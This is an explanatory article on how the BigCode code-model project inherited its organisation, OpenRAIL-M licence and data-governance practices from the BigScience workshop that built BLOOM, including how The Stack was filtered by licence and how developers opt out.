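# What BigCode inherited from BigScience and BLOOM

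## How did BigCode grow out of the BigScience workshop?

BigScience and BigCode are open research collaborations that built large language models. Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets, hosted BigScience in 2021 and 2022 as a workshop made up mostly of volunteers. In July 2022 the workshop released BLOOM, a model for 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. That September, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, a maker of business software, announced BigCode, which used a similar way of working to build models that write computer code. BigCode's models are SantaCoder, StarCoder and StarCoder2.

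A language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text; the predictive keyboard on a phone, the comparison in CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, does the same on a small scale. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, define the task over tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it:

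$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Training data is the text from which a model learns these probabilities, by adjusting internal numbers called parameters (BLOOM has 176 billion). A code repository is a folder containing a program's source files and their history of changes, often hosted on a public site such as GitHub. A permissive licence, such as MIT, lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code under light conditions. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a derived work to keep the same terms. Code was one of many components of BLOOM's training data but nearly all of BigCode's, so licence terms mattered to BigCode from the start. In the launch announcement, *BigCode*, ServiceNow promised to use only repositories with permissive licences.

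### A grant of computer time

BigScience began in late 2020, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face started talking with Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the French public bodies that respectively built and run the supercomputer Jean Zay. The machine had close to 2,700 GPUs, the chips used to train large language models. According to *BigScience*, a case study by the organisers (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), they were soon discussing how to train a model of around 100 billion parameters. Companies were training most models of that size in private, without oversight from other researchers or the people the models might hurt. According to Le Scao and colleagues, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models before BigScience.

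BigScience took shape in January 2021 as a request for computing time that named openness, inclusion and responsibility as its driving values. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that BigScience valued the resulting grant at about €3 million. The final training run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022.

The organisers divided the work among working groups, each with a few chairs. They first proposed 10 groups based on the expertise they already had, invited participants to start more as needed, and ended with 30. Some groups worked on the model's design or the engineering of such a large training run. Others sourced and governed the data, built evaluations or studied the law. A few, such as those on biomedical and historical texts, had little to do with BLOOM, because the organisers wanted the workshop to help participants with their own research. Members could join several groups and read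 nearly all the working documents. Groups made decisions by consensus and were supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was affected by a choice or knew the subject before moving on.

BigScience wrote an ethical charter to hold the collaboration together. Its drafters chose value pluralism, under which members could rank the shared values differently but could not dismiss any of them as lesser. They also separated intrinsic values, which were meant to last, from extrinsic values, which served the intrinsic ones and could change. Inclusivity, for example, was an intrinsic value, and working across disciplines was an extrinsic value that supported it. Few people engaged until a first draft existed, and the organisers settled the final version by questionnaire, which reached busy members but left less room to debate individual points. In the charter, BigScience also committed itself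 to tools for tracking and reducing the energy use and carbon footprint of what it made. The legal and ethical groups later wrote a Responsible AI License for BLOOM, which lets anyone use the model but forbids listed uses.

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the released artifacts for 365 of them, about three in ten. That number is a minimum, since organising and arguing leave fewer traces than code does, but it is a better measure of the working project than the number of registrations. BigScience cited more than 70 countries at the release, while Akiki and colleagues give 38, which is the number of countries where 308 of the traced contributors lived.

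Even by the lower figures, BigScience was unusual, because most open language models are developed by a small team and released only afterwards. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) names BigScience among the few grassroots projects that pioneered developing models as a community from the start.

### What the organisers would have changed

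According to the same case study, BigScience never became a legal entity because setting one up would have taken too long. Staying informal also let researchers employed in industry join without asking their managers to approve membership of a formal consortium. But it made participation harder for companies with powerful legal departments, and the project could neither pay contributors nor cover expenses such as licensing fees. The work depended on each person's motivation and the time they had left after other deadlines.

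Working by consensus was also hard to reconcile with a fixed schedule. The allocation on Jean Zay determined when the training data had to be ready, so groups worked in parallel on tasks they would rather have done in order. For instance, rules for governing data should have come before the search for data. When a decision or a milestone could not wait, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to it. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without this help. Two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, served as technical programme managers, and the organisers strongly recommend that later projects fund such posts early.

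They are less sure about scope. A much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model by filtering an existing web dataset, and planning would have been easier. But that would not have served the project's main purpose, which was to involve ethicists, lawyers and social scientists before the model existed.

A closing survey is weak evidence of what participants thought, because only 24 people replied, about 2% of those registered, and they were probably not typical. They rated communication within their groups highly and communication between groups much lower. People who joined late had trouble getting oriented among so many channels. Asked what to do differently, most respondents wanted a bit more steering, a chance to join earlier and more funding. Almost 70% of respondents said they would take part in a follow-up project.

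### Two companies and a steering committee

One such project was already under way. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow's research arm had raised the idea with Wolf in Utrecht. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), BigCode's public account of how it ran, BigScience inspired de Vries, who saw that the two companies shared an interest in developing code models openly. A ServiceNow team then spent several months before the September launch downloading and filtering public code, so preparations probably began before BLOOM's release or very soon after.

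Members of both projects acknowledged that BigCode grew out of BigScience. Akiki and colleagues list BigCode as a follow-up project. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) write that BigScience inspired BigCode and that BigCode's working groups are organised "as in BigScience". ServiceNow's later retrospective, *BigCode, from research to product*, credits BigScience's "best practices" without listing them. BigScience's members had hoped others would imitate them, and wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that they wanted to show other researchers a working example of a large, distributed organisation built on shared values.

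What BigCode's founders set up was nonetheless a different kind of organisation.

| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Working groups, by consensus | Working groups first, with a steering committee as the last resort |
| Who may join | Open registration, with recruiting well beyond machine learning | People with a professional research background and time to commit |
| Who pays | The French state for computing; Hugging Face for support staff and storage | ServiceNow and Hugging Face |
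| Whose computers | Jean Zay, a public supercomputer | The two companies' GPU clusters |
| Scope | A 176-billion-parameter multilingual model and wide research around it | Models for code, with a first target of 12 billion parameters |

BigCode is based on a research collaboration agreement between the two companies, which set out what they would build together and the terms on which they would invite others to take part. BigScience's organisers had considered forming a legal entity that could raise money and hire, but the agreement did not create one. It made the sponsors' commitments firmer but changed little for the volunteers, although named contributors to the research paper received a T-shirt.

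De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the steering committee. Disputes that members could not settle went first to the head of the working group and then to the committee, which broke ties. BigCode's *Organization* page describes the same process. ServiceNow's retrospective instead emphasizes that the committee sped things up by "making the final decisions". Both descriptions can be true, and the working groups did hold real authority. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the working group on law, ethics and governance decided to remove a set of malicious code files and not to release it, although security researchers might have found it useful. However, founding a new group now required the committee's approval.

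BigCode recruited more narrowly than BigScience, whose organisers had sought out national libraries, grassroots organisations and advocacy groups while the project's goals were still open. BigCode expected applicants to belong to a research organisation, in a university or a company, and to work on the technical, ethical or legal side of code models, though it invited guest experts to particular discussions. It still had 675 participants by May 2023. Its members came from 62 countries, with 222 in the United States. ServiceNow later put the membership above 1,200, about the number who had registered for BigScience.

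Hughes and colleagues estimate that Hugging Face and ServiceNow employees put in the equivalent of six full-time staff over the course of BigCode, and that volunteers contributed at least as much time. This figure isn't comparable to BigScience's two programme managers, because other Hugging Face employees also worked on BLOOM. BigScience had no funds for expenses beyond computing, whereas for BigCode, Hugging Face spent $39,000 on crowd workers to label personal information in code, and ServiceNow paid about $6,000 for a meetup in New Orleans.

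BigCode trained SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on 96 GPUs at ServiceNow. At launch it planned to train StarCoder there too, but it instead used 512 newer GPUs in a Hugging Face cluster. BigCode's own sponsors supplied the machines, so the project did not depend on a public allocation. It split the work into two cycles, with SantaCoder in November and December 2022 and the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder models from January to April 2023.

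The narrower scope also gave BigCode a clear goal, which was to match Codex, an OpenAI model for code that outsiders could use only through a paid service. Le Scao and colleagues report that BLOOM solved 15.5% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test set at the first attempt, while a 12-billion-parameter Codex model, less than a tenth of BLOOM's size, solved 28.8%. That gap left room for a project devoted to code, although BigCode's founders do not give BLOOM's score as their reason.

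These changes match BigScience's complaints well: the committee fits the call for steering, the agreement fits the missing legal entity, and the six staff fit the advice on programme managers. But the founders do not explain the changes that way. Akiki and colleagues published their lessons after BigCode's launch, which they mention as very recent, so the case study cannot have been the template, though Wolf, who co-wrote it, could have brought the same lessons to Utrecht himself. Two companies splitting the cost of a project would also want a contract and a joint committee whatever had happened at BigScience, and ServiceNow would naturally offer the cluster it already owned. The same doubt applies to smaller resemblances. BigCode published the carbon emissions of its training runs (124 kilograms for SantaCoder, 16.68 tonnes for StarCoderBase), in line with BigScience's charter, but the practice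 could have come from elsewhere.

### The people who worked on both

Of the 67 names on the StarCoder paper's author list, 19 also appear on BLOOM's much longer one: Christopher Akiki, Loubna Ben Allal, Jenny Chim, Danish Contractor, Manan Dey, Nour Fahmy, Yacine Jernite, Sasha Luccioni, Mayank Mishra, Chenghao Mou, Niklas Muennighoff, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Manuel Romero, Hailey Schoelkopf, Paulo Villegas, Leandro von Werra, Thomas Wang, Thomas Wolf and Jian Zhu. This count ignores capitalization and accepts longer forms of a name, so Sasha Luccioni matches Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Manuel Romero matches Manuel Romero Muñoz. It is based on names alone, so a common one such as Jian Zhu could belong to two people.

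By the same method, BigCode's earlier papers had a higher share of BigScience veterans. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), which describes BigCode's first dataset, has 7 veterans among its 13 authors, and the SantaCoder paper has 18 among its 41. The share fell to 28% in the StarCoder paper because newcomers arrived while the number of veterans held steady. Across the three papers, 25 names also appear on BLOOM's author list.

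BigCode's link to BigScience was mainly through Hugging Face. BigCode's original leadership and core team had four people from Hugging Face and four from ServiceNow. Only the four from Hugging Face (von Werra, Wolf, Ben Allal and Muñoz Ferrandis) are BLOOM authors. The ServiceNow members may still have registered for the workshop and followed it, since more than 800 people registered without leaving a traced contribution. Jernite, one of BigScience's organisers, joined the core team later and co-wrote the governance card.

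Both projects credited people by task, so readers can see who kept doing the same job. Mou worked on the data for both, and in Hugging Face's *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023) he describes duplicate files as a problem the two projects shared. The BLOOM and SantaCoder papers both list Muennighoff and Dey under evaluation. Mishra moved from engineering on BLOOM to inference (running a finished model) on SantaCoder.

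Licensing has the highest proportion of shared contributors. Ben Allal and colleagues credit ten people with SantaCoder's licence, and six of them (Muñoz Ferrandis, Contractor, Akiki, Jernite, Huu Nguyen and David Lansky) are listed in the BLOOM contributor category that includes work on its licence. That category also covers the charter, the model's documentation and studies of privacy and carbon emissions, so it does not prove that all six drafted BLOOM's terms.

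## How did the licence written for BLOOM become BigCode's licence?

Contributors who moved from BigScience to BigCode could bring the licence written for BLOOM with them. While BLOOM was in training, developers of large models usually either kept the weights (the learned parameters) in-house or shared them with a few partners, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. The other usual approach was to publish the weights under an ordinary open-source licence, which allows every use. A lawyer writing for Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, argued that secrecy had worked as a safeguard only while training was too expensive for open communities.

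BigScience existed to publish its model, but its members worried about discrimination and the treatment of sensitive information, and an open-source licence would have given them no say over either. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked on the licences of both projects, wrote in *Responsible AI Licenses* (2023) that a developer who uses an open-source licence can be telling users to do whatever they like because the developer doesn't care. He conceded that some would call this a caricature.

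*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), by Danish Contractor, Jenny Lee and colleagues, had already proposed a middle way, in which developers would make limits on use legally enforceable by writing them into their licences. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes such licences, then developed one for BLOOM with BigScience.

### What the BLOOM licence does

BigScience's licence for BLOOM, dated 19 May 2022, begins by granting anyone the right to copy, adapt and distribute the model, free of charge and anywhere in the world, and to sell products built on it. The grant covers patents as well as copyright.

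An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Some are broad, such as using BLOOM "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while others concern a particular field, such as using it "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Users must also disclose that text is machine-generated wherever they publish it.

Anyone who passes BLOOM on must write the restrictions into the new agreement as an enforceable provision, provide a copy of the licence and require their own users to comply, so that the restrictions bind more than the first person to download the model. The same applies to derivatives, including models trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it. This resembles copyleft but requires less to be passed on. A company can keep its modified version private and set its own price and terms, as long as it keeps the restrictions.

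### Four versions in a year

The licence's name soon confused people. After the release, many asked whether BLOOM was open, and Meta was releasing models under licences that also restricted behaviour but allowed only research. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, BigScience responded with a naming scheme in which "Open" means free use and redistribution, subject to the restrictions, and "M" means that the licence covers a model. BigScience issued its OpenRAIL-M on 18 August 2022. The text was almost the same as the BLOOM licence, but reworded to suit any AI model, including those that make images.

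BigCode adapted that version for SantaCoder and described the result as a stopgap until its larger model was ready. The *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (2022) added a fourteenth forbidden use, malware. The accompanying FAQ, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, gave the example of someone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on malicious code to generate more of it automatically. The earlier texts already banned illegal uses, which would cover much of this, but laws differ between countries, whereas a named restriction applies to every user.

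BigCode also dropped the duty to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. The lawyer at Sonar had called this clause perhaps the most radical in the licence, because it gave an outside party control over systems already in use, which many businesses would mind more than the ethical rules.

The final version, BigCode's OpenRAIL-M v1.0, came out with StarCoder in May 2023. In *Update README.md*, lvwerra (2022) had first given SantaCoder's Hugging Face page a generic "openrail" label. The page later showed the v1.0 licence too.

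| | BLOOM licence | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | CodeML OpenRAIL-M v0.1 | BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2022 | August 2022 | December 2022 | May 2023 |
| Written for | BLOOM | Any AI model | SantaCoder | StarCoder |
| Forbidden uses | 13 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Malware | Only through the ban on illegal use | Only through the ban on illegal use | Named | Named |
| What a distributor must pass on | The same restrictions | The same restrictions | The same restrictions | The same restrictions, or similar ones with the same purpose |
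| Model card | No duty | No duty | No duty | Keep it, and document changes to at least the same standard |
| Using the latest version | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts | No duty | No duty |

StarCoder's licence lists more forbidden uses than BLOOM's, but several of its restrictions are looser. BLOOM's licence forbids medical advice outright, while StarCoder's forbids it only as a substitute for a professional's. StarCoder's covers only uses intended to discriminate, whereas BLOOM's covers uses that have that effect. BLOOM's also bars generating information for use in law enforcement, justice or asylum cases, and StarCoder's narrows this to fully automated decisions. A police analyst who had a model summarise case files would arguably breach BLOOM's licence but not StarCoder's. When BigCode listed its core changes in the FAQ for StarCoder's licence, the only change to the restrictions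 it mentioned was the malware clause.

The disclosure rule also became narrower, and from SantaCoder onwards it applies only to content placed in public. In yjernite's discussion thread for BigScience, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one researcher had objected that the rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. BigCode did not include this change in its lists of changes, and may have made it for reasons other than this objection.

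### Making the terms fit a company's contracts

Li and colleagues, in the StarCoder paper, call the new licence "more commercially viable". They saw a problem in the duty to pass on exactly the same restrictions. The OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), an entry in a catalogue whose contents the OECD does not vet, explains that a company's lawyers might struggle to interpret the restrictions and match them with those already in their other contracts, and might even have to rewrite some of those contracts. BigCode's licence task force tested clauses against some commercial contracts in a "licensing sandbox" and noted where they clashed. BigCode then allowed users to pass on similar restrictions instead of identical ones.

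The entry does not give the number of contracts or name the companies, so it shows that BigCode looked for the problem but not that businesses found the result easier to accept. BigCode did tell Stanford CRFM, for the transparency report *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), that fine-tuned versions of StarCoder powered features of ServiceNow's Now Assist products. Two ServiceNow employees, Jennifer Robinson and Sean Hughes, are among the licence's 13 co-authors, as are Contractor, Lee and Muñoz Ferrandis.

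The other main addition was the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and data. BigCode borrowed the idea from open-source licences that require anyone sharing the code to include the licence text, and it expected the coming EU AI Act to require similar documentation.

BigCode's FAQ shows how the terms work with a company that fine-tunes StarCoder and sells it as an online coding assistant. The FAQ treats the assistant as a modification of the model, and offering a model over the internet counts as sharing it. The company's duties to its customers are as follows:

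- Its terms of service must forbid the 14 listed uses, or a similar set that achieves the same purpose, and make compliance a condition of using the assistant.
- Customers must receive a copy of BigCode's licence, with the copyright and other notices intact.
- StarCoder's model card must come with the product, along with an equally good account of what the company changed.
- The company must make clear that a model generates the code.

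SantaCoder's licence would have required the company to put the original restrictions into its terms, but StarCoder's allows it to reword them, or to place them in the product documentation if its contracts already require customers to follow it. The company does not have to publish its fine-tuned weights, and BigCode claims no rights in the code that customers generate. If the company used the model only in-house, it would have no customers to bind, but the restrictions would still apply to it.

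BigCode defines "similar" only by purpose, so two lawyers could disagree about whether a reworded clause is similar enough, and the wording may change a little each time someone passes the model on.

### Open source, and who would enforce it

None of these licences is open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to exclude particular uses, and free-software advocates also insist on the freedom to run a program for any purpose. BigCode concedes this in its FAQ. The Free Software Foundation holds that the use restrictions make the licences unethical as well as nonfree. In its April 2026 letter, reposted by wxie (2026) in *RAIL*, the foundation argues that people who want software to reduce social injustice should oppose limits on how others can use it.

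Supporters of the licences answer that openness does nothing about harm. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, a panel proposal published by the Open Source Initiative, made that case and asked whether the open source definition suits AI at all. The disagreement is partly about values, so better drafting cannot settle it. The licences are harder to defend on the practical question of whether their restrictions prevent harm.

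Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, noticed that the BigScience OpenRAIL-M licence requires distributors to make its restrictions enforceable but does not specify who may enforce them or whether anyone must. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him. He could not tell whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether the company that improved the model had to act. He thought a stronger licence could give victims of misuse a clear right to enforce it.

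The lawyer at Sonar raised the more basic doubt that a court might decide nobody needs a copyright licence to use a trained model, since copyright protects creative expression and a model is a huge array of numbers. Even a valid licence would do little against serial harassers, because they don't read licences. The medical clause, one of those BigCode later narrowed, looked more promising because hospitals and device makers employ people to check compliance.

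In its post, the RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to the discretion of whoever releases the model. It argues that the restrictions deter misuse because a lawsuit is always possible, but admits that their presence alone may not be enough. Muñoz Ferrandis wrote that "enforcement is not a duty". In his view, the point is to give everyone who passes on the model the ability to object, and to build a habit of respecting the restrictions over time, as programmers came to respect the terms of the GPL.

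BigCode's final text addresses some of these problems. It makes compliance an express condition of the grant, no longer describes the grant as irrevocable, and states that the document is a contract as well as a copyright and patent licence. BigCode could therefore still sue for breach of contract if a court found no copyright in the weights. But the contract is between the user and the licensor, and gives the harassment victim Mitchell describes no express right to sue.

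There is little sign that anyone has enforced these terms. BigCode told Stanford's researchers in 2024 that people could report violations by email or on its public pages and that it would consider "all appropriate enforcement actions", but it did not describe a case in which it had taken any. It also had no way to detect StarCoder's output, and StarCoder has no built-in way to cut off a user who runs a downloaded copy. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) called tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking" and noted that courts had not tested such clauses. Contractor, one of its four authors, was among the people who had promoted the idea. Without a way to find violations, the terms mainly deter companies that would have read the licence anyway.

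### Which models still carry it

BigCode's *How we manage IP* commits the project to releasing every model it makes under an OpenRAIL licence, while its code is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Following that policy, BigCode released StarCoder2 in February 2024 under the same BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1.0 licence as StarCoder.

Hugging Face went back to the kind of licence that BigScience had found insufficient for BLOOM when it released SmolLM3, its own small general-purpose language model, outside BigCode. The model came out in July 2025 under Apache 2.0, which forbids no uses. This did not breach BigCode's policy, which did not cover SmolLM3.

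Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma have use restrictions that overlap with BigScience's, although each company wrote its own terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no use restrictions.

Restrictions of this kind seem to have spread more slowly than open models. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences at the end of 2023, when the licences covered more than 20% of models. By May 2025, they covered 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, or about 78,000 models, while open-source licences covered 61.5%. The two counts may not classify licences in the same way, and both include terms like Llama's, so they measure the adoption of use restrictions in general,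 not of the text BigCode took from BigScience.

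## What did BigCode change about data governance and consent?

Data governance covers whose writing may go into a model, who can object, and what happens when they do, whereas OpenRAIL-M governs how people use the finished model. BigScience drew up an ambitious data governance plan and carried out part of it. BigCode chose a simpler arrangement that it could apply to millions of repositories.

### The scheme BigScience designed

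Researchers who build a dataset usually decide alone how to share it. The people whose words it contains rarely hear about those decisions and have little means of contesting them. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, set out the alternative that BigScience's data governance working group had designed. It divides responsibility among six kinds of participant:

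- **Data rights-holders** are the people and organisations who created the data or whom it describes. They decide whether to share it.
- **Data providers**, such as a newspaper or an archive, make data available and can set conditions on its use.
- **Data hosts** store the data and remove items when a rights-holder has a legitimate objection.
- **Data modellers** train systems on it.
- **Data helpers** are lawyers and advocacy groups who check decisions against local law and the interests of the people affected.
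- **A Data Stewardship Organization** brings all of these together and supplies standard contracts to those who can't afford to draft their own.

Conditions on the use of data still apply when the data is shared. For example, if a newspaper allows only research use, the host must write that limit into its contract with the modeller, much as OpenRAIL-M requires distributors to pass on its restrictions. The scheme also calls for hosts in many countries, so that someone who objects can deal with a host under a legal system they know.

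Removal is the hardest part to make work. Deleting a text from the host's copy achieves little if other laboratories have their own copies. The scheme therefore forbids modellers from passing the data on and lets hosts require them to fetch an updated version after a fixed time. Honouring removal requests also makes experiments harder to repeat, because researchers need the same data and the dataset keeps changing.

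### What ROOTS put into practice

BigScience had too little time before training to set up the international organisation, but it applied parts of the scheme to ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte dataset on which it trained BLOOM. According to Le Scao and colleagues, it sought explicit permission from some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a collection of scientific papers. It kept the 498 component datasets separate until late in the processing so that it could trace each text and treat it according to its source. It then released only the 223 components it could distribute given their licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians.

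Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) report in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that 62% of the text in ROOTS came from sources that participants had selected and documented. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of pages from a public archive of the web. BigScience included OSCAR partly to keep BLOOM comparable with earlier models, and partly because it would otherwise have had about a third less data than its computing budget called for. Laurençon and colleagues admit that this conflicted with the project's values of consent and privacy, since it was "next to impossible" to identify the individual authors and ask them. BigScience therefore had explicit permission from a few institutions, but not from most of the people who wrote the web pages.

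BigScience took its programming code from a collection of GitHub files on BigQuery, Google's database service. It removed exact duplicates and filtered files by features such as length and the share of alphabetic characters. Laurençon and colleagues disclose that a bug in the pipeline also kept only code under GPL licences. BLOOM was therefore trained on copyleft code, which BigCode later chose to leave out.

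### Why code is easier to trace

A GitHub repository belongs to a named account, and its owner can attach a licence. Web pages rarely have either. A project that collects code can therefore sort it by licence and check that a person asking for removal controls the repository.

Both advantages have limits. Most repositories have no licence that software can detect, and programmers copy one another's files constantly. When BigCode's team downloaded GitHub, only about one file in ten was unique.

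BigCode's debt to BigScience is easier to document in data governance than in its organisation. Kocetkov and colleagues cite the scheme by Jernite and colleagues for the view that people who write code should have meaningful control over its use in training. Yacine Jernite and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote both papers. The download ran from November 2021 to June 2022, the month the scheme was published, so the scheme can have had little influence on it. The scheme more plausibly influenced how BigCode then filtered the files and let their owners object.

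### How BigCode built The Stack

BigCode built the first version of its dataset, The Stack, in four steps:

1. **Finding repositories.** The team took 220.9 million repository names from GHArchive, a public record of activity on GitHub from 2015 to March 2022. It managed to copy 137.4 million of them. Owners had deleted some of the others or made them private.
2. **Detecting licences.** Where an owner had set a licence through GitHub's website, GHArchive supplied it. For other repositories, the team ran a program that looks for licence files and estimates which licence each contains. About 82% of all the repositories had no detectable licence, and BigCode excluded them.
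3. **Filtering.** A repository passed if every licence the program found in it was permissive. A file passed if it appeared in at least one such repository.
4. **Removing near-duplicates.** The team compared files by the words they shared and produced a second version of the dataset without close copies.

The third step had a known weakness. If someone had wrongly copied a GPL file into a project under the MIT licence, that file could enter The Stack as permissive code. BigCode asked users to report such cases.

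In the 30 programming languages of the first release, the licence filter reduced 29.6 terabytes of code to 3.1. To measure how this affected performance, Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on Python code with and without the filter. They removed near-duplicates and files that contained the test problems from the training data, then gave each model 100 attempts at every problem in HumanEval. The model trained on code under any licence, or none, solved 46% of the problems, while the one trained on permissively licensed code solved 36%. The lower score still equalled that of a similarly sized version of Codex, the commercial system BigCode had set out to match.

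The first release, in October 2022, mistakenly treated three weak copyleft licences, the MPL, LGPL and EPL, as permissive. These licences require changes to the licensed files or library to stay under the same terms but allow people to combine the licensed code with other code. Someone pointed out the error after the experiments. BigCode removed the three licences in v1.1, released that December, and adopted a list of permissive licences kept by the Blue Oak Council, a group that classifies software licences. The error affected less than 0.5% of the Python data, so the team did not repeat its experiments.

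BigCode's *Datasets* page records that v1.1 expanded the dataset from 18 licences to 193 and from 30 programming languages to 358 (Kocetkov and colleagues give 370). The dataset grew to 6.4 terabytes, mostly because of the added languages, since the permissive code in the original 30 languages increased only from 3.1 to 3.4 terabytes.

| | Code in ROOTS | The Stack v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Google's collection of GitHub files | BigCode's own download of GitHub |
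| Size | About 175 gigabytes | 6.4 terabytes |
| Programming languages | 13 | 358 |
| Licences | GPL only, because of a bug | 193 licences that BigCode classed as permissive |
| Near-duplicates | Almost a third of the data | Removed in a separate version, which BigCode recommends for training |

### How a developer opts out

A developer who has published projects under the MIT licence but does not want models to learn from them can check whether they are in The Stack. BigCode opened a search page for this, "Am I in The Stack", in November 2022, and it lists the projects in the dataset for a given GitHub username. The page has a link for sending a removal request through GitHub, which takes two clicks for someone already logged in. The request can cover some or all of the projects, and can include commits (records of changes) and issues (discussion threads).

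BigCode then checks that the account making the request owns the repositories. If the names match, it leaves the projects out of the next version and stores the request so that the projects stay out of later ones. The original process was slower because developers had to fill in a form, wait for an invitation to a private repository and post a request there for a person to verify. They also could only remove everything or nothing.

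Only a repository's owner can object, so someone who wrote half the code in another person's project cannot withdraw it through this process. Hughes and colleagues explain that BigCode wanted to mirror GitHub's rules, under which the owner controls the repository, and this also let BigCode validate requests automatically. Kocetkov and colleagues had planned to extend removal to contributors who did not own the repository.

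Even after a developer opts out, copies of their code in other people's repositories stay in The Stack unless the owners of those repositories opt out too.

BigCode also cannot remove code from a model that has already been trained on it. Training spreads a file's influence across the model's parameters, and removing that influence afterwards is an unsolved problem. BigCode trained StarCoder on v1.2 of The Stack, which left out code whose owners had objected by 9 February 2023. A developer who opted out that March could keep their code out of the next dataset, but StarCoder could still have been trained on it.

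### Keeping other people's copies up to date

Removing code from The Stack would have little effect if everyone who had downloaded the dataset kept the old version. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* lists three conditions that users must accept before downloading. They must follow each file's original licence, update their copy to the latest version the maintainers name as usable, and impose the same terms on anyone they give access to. BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months and email users when the usable version changed. If it could no longer maintain the dataset, it planned to stop distributing it in its existing form and tighten the terms, including those on training new models.

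Like BigScience's scheme, BigCode's requires users to fetch fresh versions of the data and passes conditions on to the next user. But BigCode dropped the ban on redistribution, which Jernite and colleagues had considered essential to meaningful deletion. Anyone who accepts the terms can download The Stack and host a copy. Hughes and colleagues report 50,200 downloads by May 2023, so honouring a single deletion request could depend on thousands of people replacing their files. If they don't, the terms give BigCode grounds to complain, but the old copies remain on users' disks.

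In return, other researchers could inspect BigCode's training data, report mislicensed files and train their own models on it, whereas BigScience could distribute fewer than half of ROOTS's components. Most of the scheme's other roles also disappeared. BigCode had no providers to negotiate contracts with and no independent stewardship body, and its own legal and ethical working group took on much of the helpers' job.

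### Personal data and attribution

Public code often contains email addresses, passwords and the secret keys that programs use to log in to other services. BigScience had searched the OSCAR web pages in ROOTS for fixed patterns, such as the form of an email address, and masked the matches. BigCode tried pattern matching and commercial software on code and judged both inadequate. It paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark personal information in 12,000 samples, then trained a detection model on the marked samples.

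Hughes and colleagues report an F1 score of 90% for the detector, a measure that combines the share of items it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. BigCode used the detector to mask names, email addresses, IP addresses, keys and passwords in StarCoder's training data, but The Stack itself may still contain sensitive information, according to its dataset card.

BigCode also released search tools with SantaCoder and StarCoder to help people credit the original programmers. A user can paste in code the model has produced, check whether it appears in the training data, and find the likely source and its licence. The model doesn't run this search itself, so a user who never runs it will not learn that a passage is a near-copy.

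### Does a permissive licence amount to consent?

Hughes and colleagues place BigCode's approach "between implicit and explicit consent". Developers use licences to express how others may reuse their work, and those who choose an open-source licence often want broad reuse, so including their code follows a wish they have already expressed. But Hughes and colleagues concede that many developers chose their licences before the recent advances in code models and may not have considered training. The opt-out is meant to let those developers withdraw their code if BigCode has misjudged their wishes.

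BigCode's opt-out process works only for people who hear about it. A programmer who abandoned a project in 2016 and has never heard of BigCode does nothing, just like one who approves of the dataset. Jernite and colleagues had noted that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR may require consent that people can revoke and that covers specific, clearly explained purposes. BigCode lets owners withdraw code from future versions of the dataset, but the MIT licence does not list purposes, and nobody explained BigCode's purpose to most of the people affected.

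BigCode has some evidence that developers do not mind models learning from their permissively licensed code. Early in 2023, its members held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mainly from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about the practice, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But the participants belonged to open-research organisations or had come to events about open data and digital rights, so they were more likely than most programmers to know about The Stack and sympathise with its aims.

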